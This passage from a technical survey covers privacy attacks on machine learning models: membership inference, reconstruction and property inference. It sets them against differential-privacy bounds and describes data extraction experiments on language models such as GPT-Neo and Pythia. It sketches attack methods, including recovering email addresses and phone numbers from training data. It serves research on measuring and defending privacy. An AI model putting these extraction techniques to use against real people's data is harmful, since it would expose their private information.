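Levi and Dagan remove the need for a complete list in one setting, stochastic convex optimisation. In these learning problems, every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, so a learner that keeps reducing the loss can't get stuck far from the best answer. In their example, each record is a list of $d$ numbers that differ only in sign, and the learner looks for weights that point in the same direction as the average record. A learner that averages its training records leaves a trace of each one, because the average is slightly closer to those records than to new ones.

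There are too many possible records to test each one, so Levi and Dagan design a distribution with a hidden structure that lets an attacker calculate candidates from the model. They sort the possible records into $n^2/\delta$ categories, each containing a huge number of records. Within a category, some of a record's numbers are fixed and the rest fall into blocks, with the same sign throughout each block. To find a training record in that category, the attacker adds up the model's rescaled weights over each block and takes the sign of the total. This yields one candidate per category, and the attacker uses a membership test to decide whether to keep it.

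This attack provably recovers a constant fraction of the training records from any learner that is accurate on every distribution and uses close to the minimum number of records needed for that accuracy. That minimum grows as one over the square of the permitted error. A defence weaker than differential privacy can't protect a learner in this range, because the proof applies to every such learner. Differentially private learners avoid the problem by using more records, and the number they need grows with $d$.

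The theorem doesn't show that any particular model leaks. The harmful distribution depends on the learner, and nobody knows whether natural data have a similar structure. Neural networks fall outside the theorem because their loss isn't convex. The theorem also requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^8$, so with 1,000 training records, each record would need around $10^{24}$ numbers, even ignoring further factors in the formula.

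Levi and Dagan also prove that any learner can be made safe on one distribution known in advance, given a larger training set than the main theorem assumes. The learner first checks whether the average of its data is close to the known average. If it is, the learner ignores the data and returns the best weights for the known distribution. These weights reveal nothing about the patients except that the check succeeded. This has little practical use, since a hospital that already knew the best weights wouldn't need to train a model, but it shows that a theorem of this kind can't rely on one fixed distribution that is dangerous for every learner.

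### When non-members come from somewhere else

The separation between membership and property inference also explains a large disagreement about how well differential privacy works. Humphries and colleagues studied a membership inference game with several hospitals. The challenger picks one hospital, trains a model on its patients, and gives the attacker either a training record or the record of a patient from another hospital. The attacker doesn't know which hospital supplied the training data.

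They found that ordinary membership attacks became much stronger. When they split census records into two clusters of similar people and trained on one, the attacks came close to a perfect advantage at $\varepsilon \ge 1$, far above the limit that differential privacy sets in the usual game. The effect was weaker with real divisions, such as four collections of heart patients from different institutions. They concluded that earlier tests had seriously underestimated the risk of membership inference. They didn't consider differential privacy broken, because its guarantee covers single records and here all the training records share a common origin.

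Salem and colleagues give a different interpretation. They prove that for any attack in this game,

$$\text{advantage}_{\text{mixture}} \le \max_i\, \text{advantage}_{\text{membership},\,i} + \max_{i \ne j}\, \text{advantage}_{\text{property},\,i,j}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ stand for hospitals. The membership part is the ordinary game within one hospital, and the property part is telling which of two hospitals supplied the training data.

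The proof adds a third group, new patients from the training hospital whose records were not used in training. Suppose an attack labels as members 80% of the training records, 70% of new patients from the same hospital and 20% of patients from elsewhere. Its total advantage is 0.6, of which 0.1 (80% minus 70%) comes from recognising training records and 0.5 (70% minus 20%) comes from recognising the hospital. Differential privacy limits the first part but not the second, so the total can be high even when its guarantee holds.

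One of Humphries and colleagues' own experiments supports this interpretation. They varied the share of men in the training data while keeping the non-members evenly split between men and women. When the training set was all women, an attack on a model with very strict differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) did about as well as an attack on an unprotected model trained on equal numbers of men and women. When the training set was all men, an attack that labelled the records with the lowest loss as members did worse than chance. Women's incomes were easier to predict in these data, so the attack tended to label women as members whether or not the model had trained on them.

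Property inference can still harm Ana. If a model reveals that its training data came from an HIV clinic near her home, people may conclude that she was a patient there, and they may be right. But they would reach the same conclusion if the clinic had left her record out, so removing it wouldn't protect her.

Benchmarks such as WikiMIA have the same flaw, but more severely. The attacker in Humphries and colleagues' game needs the model to find out which hospital supplied the data, whereas the members in WikiMIA are always the older texts, so a classifier can identify them without the model, as the blind baselines did. A high score therefore overstates how much the model reveals about single texts. Testers can measure the error by adding unused texts from the same source and period as the training data and checking how often the attack wrongly labels them as members.

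## Measuring the three leaks on one scale

Membership inference and input reconstruction can be measured on one scale, because both attackers try to pick the right record from a set of candidates. A hospital could use that scale to work out how much noise it needs to hide Ana's membership, and how much less it needs to protect only her scan. Property inference doesn't fit on this scale, because the attacker is trying to learn a property of the training set as a whole.

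### Leaks in bits

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. Picking the right record from $n$ equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 n$ bits, since each bit halves the list. Membership takes one bit, Ana's age takes 5.9 bits if 60 ages are equally likely, and a four-digit number takes 13.3 bits.

Hayes and colleagues, in their work on DP-SGD, give the example of a training photograph of a car, where the attacker wants only the four digits on the licence plate. The image file can therefore be far larger than the information an attacker has to learn. The number of bits is also smaller when some answers are more likely than others. If 95% of people have no criminal record, learning whether someone has one gives 0.29 bits on average.

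Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, turn this into a game. The attacker knows every other record and perhaps part of Ana's. The unknown part has $M$ possible values, and the attacker must say which one the developer trained on. The attack is attribute inference if the unknown part is one field, and reconstruction if it is the whole record. When $M = 2$, the game becomes the strong membership game, in which the attacker chooses between two candidate records. Hayes and colleagues describe the same range of attacks in terms of a shortlist, which starts with only two candidates in a membership attack.

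The average number of bits a model leaks is a poor guide to an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a model leaks one bit on average about Ana's four-digit number. It might rule out half of the possible numbers, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.01% to 0.02%. But a procedure that publishes the correct number 11% of the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, also leaks one bit on average, and it gives the attacker an 11% chance. A useful limit therefore has to apply to the attacker's chance of success.

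### The limit on membership inference

Differential privacy gives such a limit for membership. When the secret is a fair coin flip, no attacker's advantage (twice the success rate, minus one) can exceed

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

If $\delta$ is negligible, the limit is about 0.46 when $\varepsilon = 1$, so the attacker can be right at most 73% of the time. When $\varepsilon = 4$, the limit is about 0.96 and the attacker can be right at most 98% of the time.

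The formula gives the advantage for the leakiest procedure that a given $\varepsilon$ allows, and a real one can leak much less. Adding just enough Gaussian noise to a result to satisfy $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 1/100{,}000$ limits the advantage to about 0.36. With this noise, results that reveal as much as $\varepsilon = 4$ permits are possible but very rare.

### One curve for membership and reconstruction

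The trade-off function $f$ describes a procedure's protection more fully than $\varepsilon$ does. Suppose an attacker knows all the records, including Ana's, and must decide whether the hospital trained on hers. For each false positive rate $\alpha$, $f(\alpha)$ is the lowest false negative rate any test can achieve. The highest possible true positive rate is therefore $1 - f(\alpha)$, and plotting it against $\alpha$ gives the ROC curve of the best possible attack.

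Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove that the same curve limits attribute inference and reconstruction by an informed adversary:

$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\text{baseline})$$

It also limits singling out, where the attacker produces a description that fits only the unknown record. The reasoning is easiest to follow with Ana's four-digit number:

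1. Any reconstruction attack can serve as a membership test, which answers "member" if the attack outputs Ana's number.
2. If the hospital trained without Ana's record, the output can't depend on her number. It matches no more often than the best blind guess, so the test's false positive rate is at most the baseline, 1 in 10,000.
3. If the hospital trained with her record, the test answers "member" exactly when the reconstruction succeeds. The true positive rate is therefore the attack's success rate.
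4. No test with that false positive rate can have a true positive rate above $1 - f(1/10{,}000)$.

For Gaussian noise the curve has a simple form. Let $\mu$ be the largest effect that one record can have on the result, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Then

$$1 - f(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \mu\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The table shows the highest success rate that the bound allows for $\mu = 1$ and for a third as much noise, $\mu = 3$. With $\delta = 1/100{,}000$, these correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.4 and 17.

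| Equally likely candidates | Bits | Baseline | Limit, $\mu = 1$ | Limit, $\mu = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10% | 39% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 10 billion | 33.2 | 0.00000001% | 0.000004% | 0.04% |

With $\mu = 1$, a four-digit number is fairly safe, although the attacker's chance of guessing it can still rise to about 33 times the baseline. With $\mu = 3$, a secret with two or ten possible values has almost no protection, but a ten-digit number is still well protected.

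An attacker can reach the 84% bound if $\mu = 1$ describes the effect of adding or removing a record, because two candidates can push the result in opposite directions. If $\mu = 1$ instead describes the effect of replacing one record with another, the true limit for two candidates is 69%, so the bound is looser than it needs to be.

Another reason to measure membership attacks at low false positive rates is that the curve at those rates determines how well records with many possible values are protected. Average accuracy provides almost no information about that part of the curve. However, the true positive rate of an actual attack such as LiRA can't replace $f$, because a better attack might exist.

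More precise bounds on the risk let developers add less noise. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of texts and required that no reconstruction attack gain more than 15 percentage points over its baseline. The model was 52% accurate with the noise required by the earlier method of calculating the risk, and 70% accurate with the noise required by the new one. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same bound to compare differential privacy with a guarantee stated in terms of information.

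### The US Census and the choice of baseline

The US Census Bureau published its 2020 state-level data with $\varepsilon = 10.6$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$. By the usual formula, an attacker who infers a person's attributes could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline, so the guarantee looks worthless. For the same amount of noise, the method of Balle and colleagues lowers this figure to 73 points, and the trade-off function to 52.

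The 52-point rise is for the worst-case baseline. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, that means a rise from about 24% to 76%, which would still be a serious leak. Kulynych and colleagues also consider an attacker who infers whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and report a gain of less than 0.001 points. The small gain is only limited reassurance, because always answering "no" is already right 99.99% of the time, which leaves almost no room for improvement. For a secret with 10,000 equally likely values, the same Gaussian approximation allows a rise from 0.01% to about 1%.

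The choice of baseline can therefore make the same data release look safe or dangerous. Kulynych and colleagues describe a "marketer", who guesses patients' HIV status from how common HIV is in the population, and a "journalist", who knows more about one particular patient. With $\mu = 1$, a baseline of 1% can rise to 9%, and one of 30% to 68%. A hospital that reported only the marketer's figure would understate the risk from the journalist. Kulynych and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation and suggest using the worst baseline for high-risk releases such as public models.

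The limit also applies only to the unit that the noise protects. For a language model trained on web pages, that unit is usually one document, so the guarantee is much weaker for Ana if her telephone number is on several pages.

### Different risks at the same epsilon

Hayes and colleagues calculated a similar limit specifically for DP-SGD and built an attack to test it. The attacker sees every noisy gradient, knows every record except the target and has a shortlist of candidates that includes the target. At each step, the attacker subtracts the known records' gradients and measures how closely each candidate's gradient aligns with the remainder. The attacker then guesses the candidate with the best total match. With ten candidates, the attack's success on CIFAR-10 came very close to the theoretical limit, so neither the attack nor the limit can be improved much in that setting.

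They then trained models on MNIST digits for 100 steps, varying the share of records used in each step and adjusting the noise to keep $\varepsilon = 4$ at $\delta = 1/100{,}000$. With ten candidates, a blind guess is right 10% of the time.

| Share of records used per step | Highest possible success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

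Two training runs can have the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and still protect a ten-candidate secret differently, because the pair restricts the trade-off curve without determining it. The gain over a blind guess can be two and a half times as large with the bigger batches. Developers who report only $\varepsilon$ leave out information they need to judge the risk of reconstruction.

### Whether to accept a larger epsilon

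Noise costs accuracy. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and obtained these results:

| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.88% |
| 10 | 89.09% |
| 100 | 91.27% |
| No privacy protection | 93.91% |

Several researchers therefore suggest a larger $\varepsilon$ where only reconstruction is a concern, such as on a social network whose membership is public. Hayes and colleagues found experimental support for this. When they gave an attacker all the gradients but no shortlist, the reconstructions became good only when $\varepsilon$ was between 100 and 1,000 for digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

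Guo and colleagues propose that $\varepsilon$ can grow in proportion to $\log M$, the logarithm of the number of possible values. They calculate that a ten-digit number at $\varepsilon = 23$ is as well protected as membership at $\varepsilon = 1$. Their $\varepsilon$ comes from a related definition that limits the average information leaked, rather than from the ordinary one. Under their bound, an attacker could still succeed every time at both settings, so the example illustrates the proportion but doesn't show that either setting is safe.

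They also tested the idea on the warfarin model, where the secret is which of three variants of a gene a patient has. They calculated how much changing the variant would alter the model, and found a setting where the attacker's advantage was at most about 0.1, although $\varepsilon$ was about 2. The general formula for membership would allow an advantage of 0.76 at that $\varepsilon$. So even when a secret has few possible values, the attacker's advantage can be well below what the general formula allows if the secret has little influence on the model.

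For images, the number of independent ways in which records vary matters more than the number of possible files. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, measure privacy with a parameter called $\rho$, which also caps the average information that a model reveals about one record at $1.44\rho$ bits. A $\rho$ of about 1.05 guarantees $\varepsilon = 8$ with $\delta = 1/100{,}000$. They prove that accurate reconstruction is impossible if $\rho$ is much smaller than $d$, the number of values in a record, as long as the values vary independently. If the values follow bell curves, the limit is

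$$\frac{\text{squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{squared error of guessing zero everywhere}} \ge e^{-2\rho/d}$$

A 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 values. With $\rho = 1{,}000$, far above any normal privacy setting, the reconstruction error would still be at least 85% of the error from guessing zero for every value.

Real images don't vary that freely, because neighbouring pixels are similar. If all the images can be described with $s$ numbers, and the attacker knows how, then $s$ replaces $d$. With $s = 100$ and the same $\rho$, the lower limit on the error is practically zero. For linear regression with noise added to the finished weights, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues give an attack that succeeds once $\rho$ is well above $s$. Their experiments on photographs showed the same pattern, though descriptions with too few numbers left out part of the image. Unlike the proof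 that reconstruction is impossible at low $\rho$, which applies to any model, the attack applies only to this kind of linear regression.

A developer who relies on a large $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on attackers not already knowing much about the record. A scan has an enormous number of possible values, but if an attacker has narrowed them down to ten, $\mu = 3$ gives almost no protection. The attacker may also want only a small part of the record, such as whether the scan shows a tumour. These weaknesses would matter at most hospitals, and at an HIV clinic membership itself is sensitive. The case for a large $\varepsilon$ is stronger when the secrets are long and random, such as passwords or account numbers, and membership in the data is public.

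*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) offers a compromise in which the noise only has to hide the difference between records within a chosen distance of each other. This takes less noise than hiding the difference between any two records. But the guarantee assumes the attacker already knows roughly what the record looks like, so it doesn't cover that rough information.

### Testing membership and extraction on the same model

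Limits describe the worst case, and actual leaks can be distributed quite differently. In the experiment with more than 4,000 language models, Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for the model with 140 million weights. Of these texts, 713 were members. They calculated how likely the model was to continue the first 50 tokens of each text with exactly the next 50. In practice, an attacker could extract none of the members. Even for the easiest one, the chance was about 1 in 100,000 per try, so the attacker would need more than 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success.

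LiRA relies on a change in a text's probability, while extraction needs the probability itself to be high. Suppose that training on Ana's notes raises the probability of a passage from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-25}$. A membership attack with good reference models could detect this 100,000-fold increase, but the model would still almost never output the passage. A standard medical phrase can be easy to extract without revealing whether Ana's notes were in the training data.

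The experiment doesn't show that membership and extraction are unrelated in general. It used a small model trained only once on each text, and extraction is easier with larger models and repeated texts. It also tested only the texts that LiRA ranked highest, so other training texts might have been easier to extract.

A membership score can help to check extracted text even if it can't predict which training texts an attacker could extract. In their attack on GPT-2, Carlini and co-authors used membership scores to pick out memorised texts from those the model had already written. Every candidate was likely enough for the model to produce, so the score only had to separate memorised texts from merely predictable ones.

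How much it helps is less clear. Ilić and colleagues suggest that their stronger attack could substantially improve this filtering step. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested other scores on GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. They gave it the first half of each of 1,000 training passages, generated 20 continuations per passage, and used each score to choose the best one. They then took the most probable continuation for each passage and tested how well the scores distinguished correct continuations from wrong ones.

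| Score | Correct continuation chosen | AUC for telling correct from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 50.8% | 0.826 |
| Min-K% | 51.0% | 0.839 |
| S-ReCaLL | 50.9% | 0.879 |

S-ReCaLL compares the continuation's probability with and without the first half of the passage. It was somewhat better at rejecting wrong continuations, but no score was noticeably better at choosing the right one. The passages came from a benchmark designed to be fairly easy to extract, so an attacker would normally get more wrong continuations and need a good filter more.

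*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) found that membership inference failed on the Pythia models but extraction worked. The membership attacks used only text generated by the models. A classifier that never queried a model distinguished training documents from test documents in the same collection with an AUC of 0.65. Adding the best attack raised the AUC by less than 0.01, which could be chance.

For the extraction test, Maricato took 500 training documents that contained an email address or telephone number. He gave the model the text just before the address or number and generated 32 continuations. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced the exact address or number for 83 documents (16.6%) without also producing it after an unrelated text. The rate was 36% when the preceding text was code or similar material and 12% when it was ordinary prose.

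The two results aren't directly comparable, because Maricato ran the membership attacks on different documents and those attacks were much weaker than LiRA. The control with an unrelated text also doesn't rule out that an address came from another training document, or that the model predicted it from a person's name and employer. Still, a hospital that ran only the membership test would have concluded that the model was safe, while anyone with the right opening text could have obtained some patients' telephone numbers.

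### Other studies of several attacks

*ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2022) tested membership inference, model inversion, attribute inference and model stealing on the same image classifiers. Models more vulnerable to membership inference tended to be harder to steal, probably because an overfitted model reveals a lot about its training records but is difficult to imitate on new ones. DP-SGD and another common defence each stopped only some of the attacks. A single privacy score for a model would hide these differences.

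*On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021) found, on three data sets, that models vulnerable to membership inference were still unlikely to reveal the exact value of an unknown field, even though the two leaks are closely related. This is because the membership attacks could tell Ana's record from a stranger's, but not from a copy with one field changed. The attacks could still often get close to the true value.

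Both tasks require choosing between two candidates, so each is worth one bit, but choosing between two nearly identical records is much harder. The number of candidates sets the baseline, but the attacker's success also depends on how differently the candidates affect the model. Counting bits is therefore not enough to convert a measured success rate for membership into one for reconstruction.

### Why property inference needs its own unit

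An attacker who decides whether the hospital's patients were 30% or 50% women also learns one bit, but that bit concerns the population and may reveal nothing about Ana. The property game of Salem and colleagues has no single record to add or remove, so the trade-off function gives no useful limit. An advantage of 0.8 in the property game measures a different kind of harm from an advantage of 0.8 in the membership game. *ML-Doctor* does not include property inference among its four attacks, so it provides no measured comparison either.

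Suri and Evans's $n_{\text{leaked}}$ is the number of random records that would have been as useful to the attacker as the model. It makes attacks on different data sets and different pairs of shares easier to compare, as long as the same version of the formula is used throughout. It can also be compared with information that is already public. If an attack estimates the share of women as accurately as a sample of 250 patients would, and the hospital has already published the sex of 5,000 randomly chosen patients, the attacker would learn little more about that share from the model.

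A value of 250 doesn't mean that the model exposed 250 patients, and it isn't comparable to the number of records that an extraction attack recovers, because the attacker may not have learned anything about any particular person. The value also can't be converted into bits of information about individuals. Suppose the attacker must decide whether a population is 20% or 50% women, and sees one random patient's sex. This reveals one bit about the patient if half the population are women, but on average only about 0.07 bits about which population is the right one.
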